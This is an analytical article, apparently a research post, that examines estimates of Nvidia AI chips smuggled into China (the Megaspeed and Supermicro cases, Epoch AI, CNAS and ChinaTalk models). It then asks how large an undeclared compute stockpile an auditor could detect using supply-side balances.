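Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, runs data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Its customers include Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which can legally rent chips abroad. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that used customs data to count Megaspeed's imports, worth at least $4.6 billion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares that count with the number of GPUs Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites.

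| Item | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Imports from 2023 to November 2025 | At least 136,000 |
| GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites | About 86,000 |
| Unexplained | About 50,000 |

The unexplained GPUs are 37% of the imports, but they did not necessarily go to China. Some may have been in storage. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Megaspeed may also have kept GPUs at sites that Nvidia did not inspect, or sold some legally to another company in the region.

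Both counts also have to define a GPU the same way. More than half of the imported GPUs were Blackwells. If the import count treated each Blackwell as two GPUs, as Jensen Huang did when he announced Nvidia's sales, and the site count did not, at least 34,000 of the 50,000 unaccounted-for GPUs would never have existed. This is hypothetical, but an auditor would have to rule it out before calling the chips missing.

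Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inspections had accounted for all the chips, which seems to conflict with its own count. The statement and the count could both be correct if Nvidia compared the servers with its sales records. According to Epoch AI, Megaspeed seems to have bought from the server maker Aivres as well as from Nvidia, and Nvidia's records might not include the Aivres servers.

Later disclosures have made the gap harder to dismiss. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's testimony that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of its shipments were blocked. Nvidia may therefore not have seen all of the hardware. Megaspeed was listed in June 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that deliveries continued. The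 Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, puts these deliveries at more than $800 million over about eight months. $787 million would buy about 23,000 GPUs at the average value of Megaspeed's earlier imports, about $33,800 each. Any that arrived after November 2025 are not included in the 136,000 GPUs.

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them controlled technology. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). This is a judgement about risk and does not establish that they diverted chips. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation but has not charged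 Megaspeed, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has announced an audit of its restricted GPUs. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. It is also unclear whether the Shanghai rack came from Megaspeed. The company showed investors images of that data centre in 2024, but Bloomberg has no evidence that it sent chips there. Even if it did, the rack's 72 GPUs would account for only 0.14% of the unexplained 50,000.

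### Supermicro servers and a buyer without enough power

The largest alleged case involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. It alleges that at least $510 million worth of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. No court has tested these claims.

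CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reports that prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. The company told The Stack that the alleged conduct broke its policies.

*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Engadget), citing Bloomberg, names the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity it needed to run the servers. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of working AI data centres.

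The officials' figure is plausible. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, with a combined capacity of 141,000 H100e. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the chips would need about 110 megawatts, or closer to 140 if each B200 needs 2 kilowatts. An auditor could therefore have found a gap by comparing OBON's purchases with its power supply, without tracing any servers to China.

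Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan was not a "red flag" and that servers can help a young company raise money for data-centre space. A company may well buy hardware before it has somewhere to run it, but the indictment alleges that the buyer bought more than it could store, which a plan to build data centres later would not explain.

The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the alleged front company provided one in every 20 dollars of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025. An estimate of world chip sales based on vendors' revenue would have correctly included the chips this company bought, but an analyst who then assigned them to Thailand would have been wrong.

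The number of chips that reached China is uncertain. The most specific allegation covers $510 million of servers, a fifth of the $2.5 billion total purchase. Those servers would contain about 29,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the total purchase reached China, because the indictment also alleges that most of the servers did. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants misled inspectors, so a site inspection that finds no problems may not prove that the chips are there.

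### From alleged cases to an estimate of all smuggling

Epoch AI lists a dozen alleged cases involving a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 H100e, or 89%. No court has ruled on whether chips reached China in either case, and prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

The evidence varies widely across the smaller cases. In the Hao Global case, which ended in a plea agreement, The Wire China reports that the buyer initially agreed to purchase more than 7,000 GPUs for about $160 million. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that the plea agreement indicates reached China. For Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, Epoch AI counts about 10,000 chips. Business Today reports that Bloomberg traced 22 of the company's servers to Shanghai. At eight chips each, that is 176 chips, less than 2% of Epoch AI's figure. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief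 executive has pleaded not guilty.

Epoch AI's export-side model starts with these cases, reduces them to allow for false or overstated allegations, then scales them up to include smuggling that nobody has detected:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China × reporting accuracy ÷ detection rate

The median reporting accuracy is 80%. The median detection rate, which is the share of smuggled compute that investigators and journalists have found, is about 25%. The table below shows a simplified version of the calculation, using the middle of Epoch AI's range for each of the two large cases. For Megaspeed, that range runs from zero to all 50,000 unexplained chips.

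| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 × 75% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 × 50% | 56,000 |
| Other cases | 282,000 − 252,000 | 30,000 |
| After allowing for reporting accuracy | 192,000 × 80% | 153,000 |
| After allowing for undetected cases | 153,000 ÷ 25% | 610,000 |

Epoch AI's full model gives a lower median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The model draws thousands of random values for each input, so its median can differ from the result of a calculation that uses only the middle values.

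The detection rate has by far the largest effect. If the other inputs stay the same, the total changes as follows:

| Detection rate | H100e smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Varying the detection rate from 10 to 80% produces almost all of Epoch AI's interval. The main text gives that range for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%. The published lower bound of 180,000 fits 80% better, though uncertainty about the individual cases could also have lowered it.

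Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that detecting smuggled chips is easier than intercepting most illicit goods, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. That is a reasonable argument for a higher rate than the one for drugs, but not for any specific rate.

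Investigators may also find large schemes more easily than small ones. If they found half the compute diverted through schemes as large as the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, and still a quarter of the rest, the estimate in the worked example would fall from 610,000 to about 350,000.

An analyst also needs to raise the model's detection rate as investigators solve more old cases. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 74 servers, and in October US authorities arrested a man accused of smuggling servers containing $300 million of AI chips. At the Supermicro case's average of about $31,000 per chip, $300 million represents about 9,600 chips. Adding them to the list without changing the other inputs would raise the model's total by about 31,000 chips. But if those shipments took place before the end of 2025, the original estimate should already have included them as undetected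 smuggling.

### Estimating sales from the number of sellers

Epoch AI's market-side model instead estimates how many smuggled chips dealers sell inside China, where reselling them is legal:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share sold through dealers

Epoch AI takes its 2024 ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller a year from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that these sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, which raises the total to about 144,000.

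For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to 20–200 sellers. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when US restrictions on the H20 gave Chinese buyers more reason to look for other chips. Across both years, its market-side estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

This result depends on a few large sellers. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and many of the sellers they described handled only dozens of chips a month. If 70 sellers each sold three dozen chips a month, they would sell about 30,000 a year, a quarter of the 118,000 in the example. Other evidence does suggest that larger sellers exist. The *New York Times* heard of an order for 2,000 chips, and CNAS found that online listings for servers offered an average of about 1,200 GPUs.

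But the number of chips on offer can exceed the number that exist, because two dealers may advertise the same shipment or one may sell it to the other. CNAS calls its own data on listings patchy and likely unreliable.

The best check on the size of the market is a *Financial Times* investigation based on contracts, company filings and interviews. It found that dealers sold at least $1 billion of restricted chips in three months of 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100e. At that rate, a full year's sales would be 176,000 H100e, just over a third of the 480,000 that Epoch AI's combined model gives for 2025. The two figures are compatible because the *Financial Times* figure is a minimum, but the documented sales support only part of Epoch AI's estimate.

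### Combining the two models

Epoch AI obtains its overall median of 660,000 H100e by drawing a random value from each model and taking a weighted average, with more weight on the export side. This is not the right way to combine the models, because both estimate the same total. If the export-side draw is 1.5 million and the market-side draw is 300,000, an equal-weight average gives 900,000, which neither draw supports.

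Averaging also narrows the interval, because two random draws seldom both land at the same extreme. The top of the range is about nine times the bottom in the export-side model and ten times in the market-side model. The combined estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a ratio of 5.5. Epoch AI acknowledges that the method narrows the interval and raises the median.

An auditor who does not know which model to trust could pool all the draws without averaging them. With equal weights and lognormal curves, which are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, this gives a median of about 610,000 and a 90% interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

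Multiplying the two models' curves, the standard method for combining independent evidence, gives a narrow range of about 270,000 to 1.3 million chips. This range would be justified if the models' errors were independent, since each model would then add new evidence. The choice of interval therefore depends on how much the models have in common.

The evidence for the two models partly overlaps. The largest inputs are different, with an indictment and customs data on the export side and counts of sellers on the market side. But five cases appear in both models, though they add up to only about 9,000 H100e, and the same few newspapers supplied much of the evidence for both. The *Financial Times* investigation also repeatedly mentions Supermicro products, so some of the same servers may be in the indictment. A fair interval would probably lie between the pooled one and the one that assumes independence.

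Diversion estimates can also be checked against other countries' chip balances. Epoch AI's median corresponds to about 466,000 chips, some 309,000 more than in all the alleged cases. If that median is right, nearly $10 billion of additional hardware, at about $31,000 per chip, must be missing from countries that recorded importing it. Southeast Asia shows some sign of an excess. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that he had never received a straight answer about how the region could use so many chips without serving customers in China. But legal rentals to Chinese companies could explain much of that demand, and nobody has published a full count of the chips installed there.

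### How CNAS and ChinaTalk compare

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two routes, one in which shell companies buy small quantities from resellers outside China and another in which cloud companies buy large quantities and send some on to China.

ChinaTalk added its own median for 2025, 312,000 H100e, to CNAS's 140,000 for 2024 to get a total of 452,000. Epoch AI compares the estimates as follows, using slightly different figures for CNAS from its published code:

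| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, chips | 136,000 | – |
| ChinaTalk, chips | – | 216,000 |
| Epoch AI, chips | 169,000 | 280,000 |
| CNAS, H100e | 103,000 | – |
| ChinaTalk, H100e | – | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI, H100e | 159,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 54% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more Blackwells. ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e, but CNAS's model includes many older A100s. By Epoch AI's conversion, this makes ChinaTalk's total about 37,000 H100e too high.

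Unlike Epoch AI's interval, which is too narrow, ChinaTalk's interval of 193,500 to 1.345 million chips is too wide unless the errors for the two years always point the same way. ChinaTalk added the lower bounds for the two years (17,500 and 176,000) and then the upper bounds (780,000 and 565,000).

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales. The estimates also depend on the same news. The Supermicro indictment led ChinaTalk to raise its lower bound on smuggling, and its median for 2025 rose by 30% from 240,000. C4ADS's count of chips named in documents is independent of these models but far too small to show which is most accurate.

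Smuggling probably adds a lot to China's total AI compute, even at the lower estimates. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of that total. ChinaTalk's figures give 53%. Grunewald's estimate is not much of an independent check on the CNAS model, because Grunewald also co-wrote that model.

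### Nvidia's denials

In May 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that Nvidia's systems were too large to smuggle, since a Blackwell system weighed nearly two tonnes. In November 2025, he again said the company had found no diversion, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

Prosecutors were pursuing cases before the first of these statements. The Business Times reports that Singapore police arrested three men in February 2025 on suspicion of misrepresenting where Nvidia hardware would go. The alleged shipments of $510 million of Supermicro servers took place in April and May 2025, although prosecutors did not make that accusation public until 2026. US prosecutors have since brought about half a dozen smuggling cases. An Nvidia employee is among those charged in Taiwan over 74 Blackwell servers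 worth nearly $40 million.

The *New York Times* investigation concludes that Nvidia ignored warning signs and sometimes violated its own block list. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on its export compliance team. Nvidia says it takes smuggling allegations seriously, is cooperating with the US investigation of Megaspeed and will strengthen its compliance programme.

Nvidia's position has since changed. In October 2026 the company called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any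 customer it believed was diverting them, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

Huang also said that diversion happened among "our customers' customers' customer". If Nvidia cannot follow its chips that far, its failure to find evidence is of little use in estimating how many reached China.

The 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would make up roughly a third of China's compute. At about $31,000 each, they would be worth $14.5 billion, less than 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2024 and 2025. The "drop in the bucket" description is therefore defensible if it refers to Nvidia's sales.

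## Combining the errors and judging the gap

An auditor can add up the estimates of a country's legal imports, domestic output and diverted chips, then subtract the declared figure. Whether the gap means anything depends on the error in the total, which is larger if the separate estimates could all be wrong in the same direction.

### Independent and shared errors

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the truth. If errors follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, so it is 3.29 standard errors wide. For two estimates with standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the standard error of their sum is

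σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The correlation ρ is 0 when the two errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. The last term disappears when ρ is 0, leaving √(σ₁² + σ₂²), and the formula reduces to σ₁ + σ₂ when ρ is 1.

Suppose an auditor estimates that Nvidia sold 600,000 chips in each of four quarters, with an error of ±10%, or 60,000 chips, per quarter. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error for the year is √4 × 60,000 = 120,000 chips, or 5%. But if the auditor used the same wrong price throughout, all four estimates are wrong in the same direction, and the error for the year is 4 × 60,000 = 240,000 chips, or 10%.

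In most real cases, the errors are partly correlated. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Huawei's shipments at 180,000 H100e in 2024 (90% interval: 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 in 2025 (450,000 to 620,000). If the errors are independent, the two-year total of 710,000 has an interval of about 620,000 to 820,000. If they are fully correlated, they add directly, and the interval widens to 580,000 to 860,000. The right interval is between these two, because both years rely on the same uncertain speed ratings for the 910B and 910C, but a mistake in one year's unit count need not affect the other year.

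Errors that affect all owners' estimates in the same way matter less when an auditor compares two owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that one company can clearly have more Nvidia chips than another even if their intervals overlap. If Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's total sales is 10% too high, its figures for Microsoft and Meta will both be 10% too high, but Microsoft's will still be larger.

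### Estimates that share a source

Suppose two research groups each estimate Nvidia's sales with a standard error of 15%. Both divide the same published revenue by prices from the same press reports, which gives them a shared error of 12%. Their separate assumptions about the mix of chip models add an independent error of 9% each. Averaging the two estimates reduces the error only to 13.6%, compared with 10.6% if their errors were fully independent. If the prices are wrong, the two estimates can agree closely and both be far off.

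Some estimates of China's compute rely on the same data. ChinaTalk takes its figures for legally imported chips and for Huawei's output from Epoch AI's data, so its agreement with Epoch AI on these figures is not evidence that either is right.

### China at the end of 2025

Epoch AI describes the nearly 300,000 H100e in alleged smuggling cases as roughly a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from those two sources. Epoch AI's tables are consistent with that figure. The legal imports in them add up to 463,000 H100e, by ChinaTalk's count, and Huawei accounts for another 710,000. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 0.29 to 1.6 million smuggled H100e gives a total of about 1.5 to 2.8 million.

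This range treats the 1.2 million as exact and leaves out every Chinese designer except Huawei. ChinaTalk counts nine others, which together add about 204,000 H100e. The largest is Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, with 70,500. The table below includes all nine.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
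| Smuggling | 663,000 | 294,000–1.59 million |
| Total, if errors are independent | 2.0 million | 1.5–3.0 million |
| Total, if errors all point the same way | 2.0 million | 1.2–3.3 million |

The errors in the three rows can reasonably be treated as independent, because the rows rest mainly on different sources (Nvidia's accounts, analysts' reports on Huawei and criminal cases). The total then has a standard error of about 450,000 H100e. Smuggling accounts for about 85% of the variance, which is the square of the standard error. Even perfect data on legal imports and domestic output would reduce the standard error only to about 420,000.

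ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China is 1.8 million H100e. The difference from 2.0 million comes entirely from its lower smuggling estimate, since the other two rows use ChinaTalk's figures. Including chips rented abroad, its total is 2.8 million, with an interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. As with its smuggling estimate, ChinaTalk calculated the lower limit by adding the lower bounds and the upper limit by adding the upper bounds. If the errors are independent, the interval is roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

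Epoch AI uses customs and production records to put China's share of world compute at 10%, which also implies about 2.0 million H100e. The match may be partly coincidence, because customs records miss many smuggled chips and the 10% also covers part of 2026.

### Estimating China's chips from the work they do

In its second estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, ChinaTalk adds up the work that Chinese AI models do and estimates how many chips that work requires, rather than counting chips.

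| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Inference running at any moment | Sum of estimated workloads | 237,000 |
| Chips deployed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips for training | 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Chips needed for both | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 |
| All of China's chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The training figure starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. ChinaTalk raises this by half, because it thinks Chinese developers have reasons to underreport, and then scales it up to cover other companies and failed experiments. Business use is the largest inference category, at 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk bases this estimate on OpenAI's figures for its largest customers and a guess that Chinese demand is about 40% of American demand.

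The result matches ChinaTalk's supply-side total of 2.8 million, and the two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. ChinaTalk takes this agreement as a sign that it may be on the right track. Its *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes the two estimates as converging on 2.5 to 2.8 million.

The match is weak evidence, because the last step divides by 20%, which multiplies everything by five. The 20% comes from conversations and commonly proposed figures, and ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30% plausible. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Errors in the workload estimates also grow, since each H100e of inference adds nine to the total. Using the bottom of ChinaTalk's range for business use, 20,000 H100e, would lower the total by about 270,000.

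The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, so it should divide only the number of chips in use by 20%, but the 558,000 already includes idle ones. Inference keeps 237,000 H100e in use, and training averages about 34,000 over the year (298 million hours ÷ 8,760). Dividing their sum by 20% gives only 1.4 million, or 0.9 to 2.7 million across ChinaTalk's range of rates.

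ChinaTalk could instead mean that only 20% of China's chips are deployed. The other 80% would then be in transit, in reserve or waiting to go online, which is hard to believe when Chinese buyers pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips.

The demand-side figure also covers Chinese companies' work wherever it runs, so it corresponds to the 2.8 million that includes chips rented abroad, not the 2.0 million in China. The figure's range is too wide to narrow either estimate.

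### Comparing the official figure

At 16-bit precision, one exaFLOP/s corresponds to about 1,000 H100s, so China's official total of 1,590 exaFLOP/s for the end of 2025 equals about 1.6 million H100e.

The official figure is within the interval of 1.5 to 3.0 million H100e, but about 440,000 below its centre. It is also about 220,000 above the central estimate for legal imports and domestic output combined. This may be because the official count includes some smuggled chips, since a local official compiling totals may have no reason to ask how a data centre got its hardware. But the 90% interval for legal and domestic supply reaches about 1.6 million, so the official figure is possible even if the count includes no smuggled chips.

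The official figure has an error too. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* quotes the data administration's estimate of about 2,450 exaFLOP/s for the end of July 2026. The industry ministry's totals for June and September imply about 2,310 for that date if growth was steady. The two agencies may count differently, which could make their totals differ by about 6%, or 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Combining this with the supply error of 450,000, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, raises the standard error only to about 460,000.

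### Explanations to rule out first

Numerical precision can change the result more than anything else. The Star reports that the machines rated at 1,882 exaFLOP/s in March 2026 would be rated at only 120 to 230 by the standard of the Top500 supercomputer list. The ministry's older figure, 90 exaFLOP/s for the end of 2024, was probably in 32-bit arithmetic. An auditor who converted it as if it were 16-bit would get 90,000 H100e, half of what Huawei alone shipped that year, and might accuse China of hiding most of its chips.

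Mixed precision is harder to spot. If operators of a quarter of China's real capacity entered 8-bit rates on a 16-bit form, that quarter would count double. The official 1,590 exaFLOP/s would then represent only about 1.27 million H100e.

Older chips matter less. The A100s that China bought before October 2022 add up to about 62,000 H100e, so scrapping all of them would lower the total by only 3%. Facilities may also contain chips that predate the balance. For example, half a million of Nvidia's V100s, released in 2017, would add about 63,000 H100e to the declared figure.

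Chips not yet installed could explain more than half of the 440,000 gap. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei and smuggling in 2025 total about a million H100e, so a three-month delay before installation would leave about 250,000 out of the installed total.

Idle or half-empty centres could instead widen the gap. Digital China Summit (2026) describes the 71.4% utilisation rate for June 2026 as a rate for racks, the cabinets that hold servers. In the hypothetical case that officials counted empty racks as full, and the same rate applied six months earlier, the 1,590 exaFLOP/s would represent only 1.1 million H100e of installed chips, which would double the gap.

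Planned capacity would inflate the official figure in the same way. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives a total of 788 exaFLOP/s at the end of June 2025, so the total grew by about 800,000 H100e over the next six months. Half a year's supply from Huawei and smugglers was only about 500,000 H100e. The difference may come from wider coverage, from chips that operators had bought earlier, or from new capacity that did not contain any chips yet. To find out which, an auditor would need a list of the centres with their opening dates.

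Double counting can inflate both the official count and the balance. In the official count, a building's owner and the cloud company renting it might both report the same servers. In the balance, an auditor might add smuggled chips that the data already include. *AI Chip Owners* states that its Chinese total excludes them, but Epoch AI (2026) records in its changelog that it added them on 30 April. If the auditor took China's total from the updated data and then added 660,000 H100e for smuggling, the gap would rise from about 440,000 to 1.1 million H100e.

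### When a gap should raise an alarm

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with uranium and plutonium. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, which draws on the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the formula

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the books, and inspectors compare it with what they measure. Where material comes as separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, the two amounts should match, and any difference needs investigating. Some difference is normal in a plant that handles powder or liquid, because each measurement has an error, so inspectors compare the difference with the standard error of the whole balance.

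AI chips can be counted individually, so someone with complete serial-number records could expect an honest declaration to match those records exactly. But an outsider who estimates the number of chips from revenue and criminal cases has to expect some gap from estimation error. That error is large enough that a fixed threshold, such as the 2% rule for carbon inventories, would flag almost every honest declaration.

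For understated compute, a suitable rule is to raise an alarm when

balance − declared compute > 1.645 × standard error

If errors follow a normal curve, an honest declaration will trigger this alarm 5% of the time. Hiding chips widens the expected gap by the number hidden. As Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains, a shift is easier to detect when it is larger relative to the standard error. An omission of 1.645 standard errors puts the expected gap at the alarm line, so the auditor would catch it only half the time. For the auditor to catch it 95% of the time, the omission must be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or 3.29 in all. That is also the width of a 90% interval, so an auditor can read the smallest reliably detectable omission from a published interval.

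The simple range for China, 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e, gives a smallest detectable omission of about 1.3 million H100e. Including the errors in legal and domestic supply raises this omission to about 1.5 million, nearly three-quarters of all the compute estimated to be in China.

These numbers are illustrative, because they assume a normal distribution and the real one is skewed. The interval extends about 0.5 million below the centre but 1.0 million above it, because the true amount of smuggling could be several times the central estimate but can't be less than zero. If the auditor uses the normal distribution, a gap of about 740,000 H100e is needed to raise an alarm. If the auditor uses the lower end of the skewed interval, about 500,000 is enough.

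The official total is 440,000 below the centre, so it passes either test, but only narrowly in the skewed case. Subtracting 250,000 for chips not yet installed reduces the gap to about 190,000. Supply data therefore give no good reason to accuse China of understating its compute at the end of 2025. They don't confirm the official figure either, since a declaration of 2.5 million would also have passed.

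The auditor has to choose an alarm level. Nuclear plants often set it at two to three standard errors to avoid false alarms. At three, an auditor would have a 95% chance of catching China only if it hid about 2.1 million H100e or more, which exceeds the central estimate of all the compute it has. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor who tested 20 honest governments or companies would have a 64% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

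If a declaration triggers the alarm, the auditor should consider precision, installation delays and the other explanations, correct both figures where the evidence allows, and repeat the test. An explanation counts only if the auditor can check how large its effect is.

### Which false claims supply data can expose

The same rule shows how much an auditor could miss at different scales. The last column compares each missed amount with the 160,000 H100s in the earlier training example. The world row assumes an error of ±10%, which is reasonable because a single mistake in subtracting Oracle's chips once inflated Epoch AI's ownership total by 5%.

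| What the auditor checks | Estimate (million H100e) | 90% interval | Smallest reliably detectable error | Equivalent in 160,000-chip clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World total | 20 | 18–22 | 4 million | 25 |
| Chips in China | 2.0 | 1.5–3.0 | 1.5 million | 9 |
| OpenAI, from its reported spending | 1.64 | 1.14–2.41 | 1.3 million | 8 |
| SpaceXAI, from two known sites | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 0.2 million | 1 |

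A 10% error in the world total is 2 million H100e, enough for about twelve such training runs at once. Even an omission of that size would trigger the alarm only about half the time. The estimate in the last row looks much better, but it relies on sites the company has described, so it would not reveal a third site the company kept secret.

Supply data can show that a declared total is too high. If China had declared 4,000 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, it would have needed about 4 million H100e on its territory, but the upper bounds for every source add up to only 3.3 million. The same applies if several developers together claim more chips than vendors sold, after the auditor has removed double counting.

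Auditors can also detect large national understatements, sometimes without estimating smuggling. Legal imports and domestic output alone gave China at least 1.0 million H100e, taking the lower end of their combined 90% interval. If Beijing had repeated its June figure of 788 exaFLOP/s at the end of the year, an auditor could have challenged it using company accounts and analysts' estimates of Chinese production. Beijing could have replied that many of the chips were not yet running, but it would have had to show where they were.

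A single hidden cluster is far too small to find this way. Leaving 160,000 H100e out of China's declaration would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 10%. In a check of the world total, the chance would stay below 7%. A secret training run on declared chips would not change the balance.

Repeating the check each year would add less evidence than independent checks would, because chips stay in service for years and errors carry over. An error in the 2024 smuggling estimate would still be in the totals for 2025 and 2026, so a gap that appears in all three years could come from that one error.

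*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that an early system for checking that states were not building nuclear weapons concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. A chip balance has an advantage over that system because it starts at the factory and includes chips whether or not anyone declares the building they end up in. It can show that a country probably has a million more H100e than it declares, but it can't show which buildings they are in.

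## Records and inspections that would narrow the gap

China could have left almost 1.5 million H100e out of its declared total at the end of 2025 without supply data reliably revealing the omission. The table shows how much that figure would fall if a new record eliminated the error in one term of the balance and the other errors stayed the same.

| Term known exactly | Record that would supply it | Smallest reliably detectable omission |
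|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.5 million H100e |
| Legal imports | Vendors' deliveries to China | 1.5 million |
| Chinese output | Chinese factories' production records | 1.4 million |
| Smuggled chips | Current locations of chips sold to other countries | 0.6 million |
| Legal imports and smuggled chips | Deliveries and locations | 0.5 million |

The most useful new record would cover chips that are supposed to be outside China. Nearly all the remaining error would then come from Chinese production.

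### Records that companies already keep

Chip vendors and server makers keep serial numbers and shipping lists. Gigabyte presumably used such records to trace the rack in Shanghai to its Malaysian customer. If analysts had Nvidia's own unit counts, they would not have to divide its revenue by a guessed price. But a shipping list usually ends with the first or second buyer, and smuggling happens further down the chain.

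TSMC's records of how many wafers and packages it makes for each customer would make the production estimate more precise, but the listed customer may not be the real buyer. Huawei, for example, bought TSMC dies through Sophgo.

Cloud providers' leases would help most in checking developers' claims. They show who uses a chip and for how long, so an auditor could remove double counting and would no longer have to infer OpenAI's capacity from its power or spending. They would also reveal Chinese companies' rentals abroad, which could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

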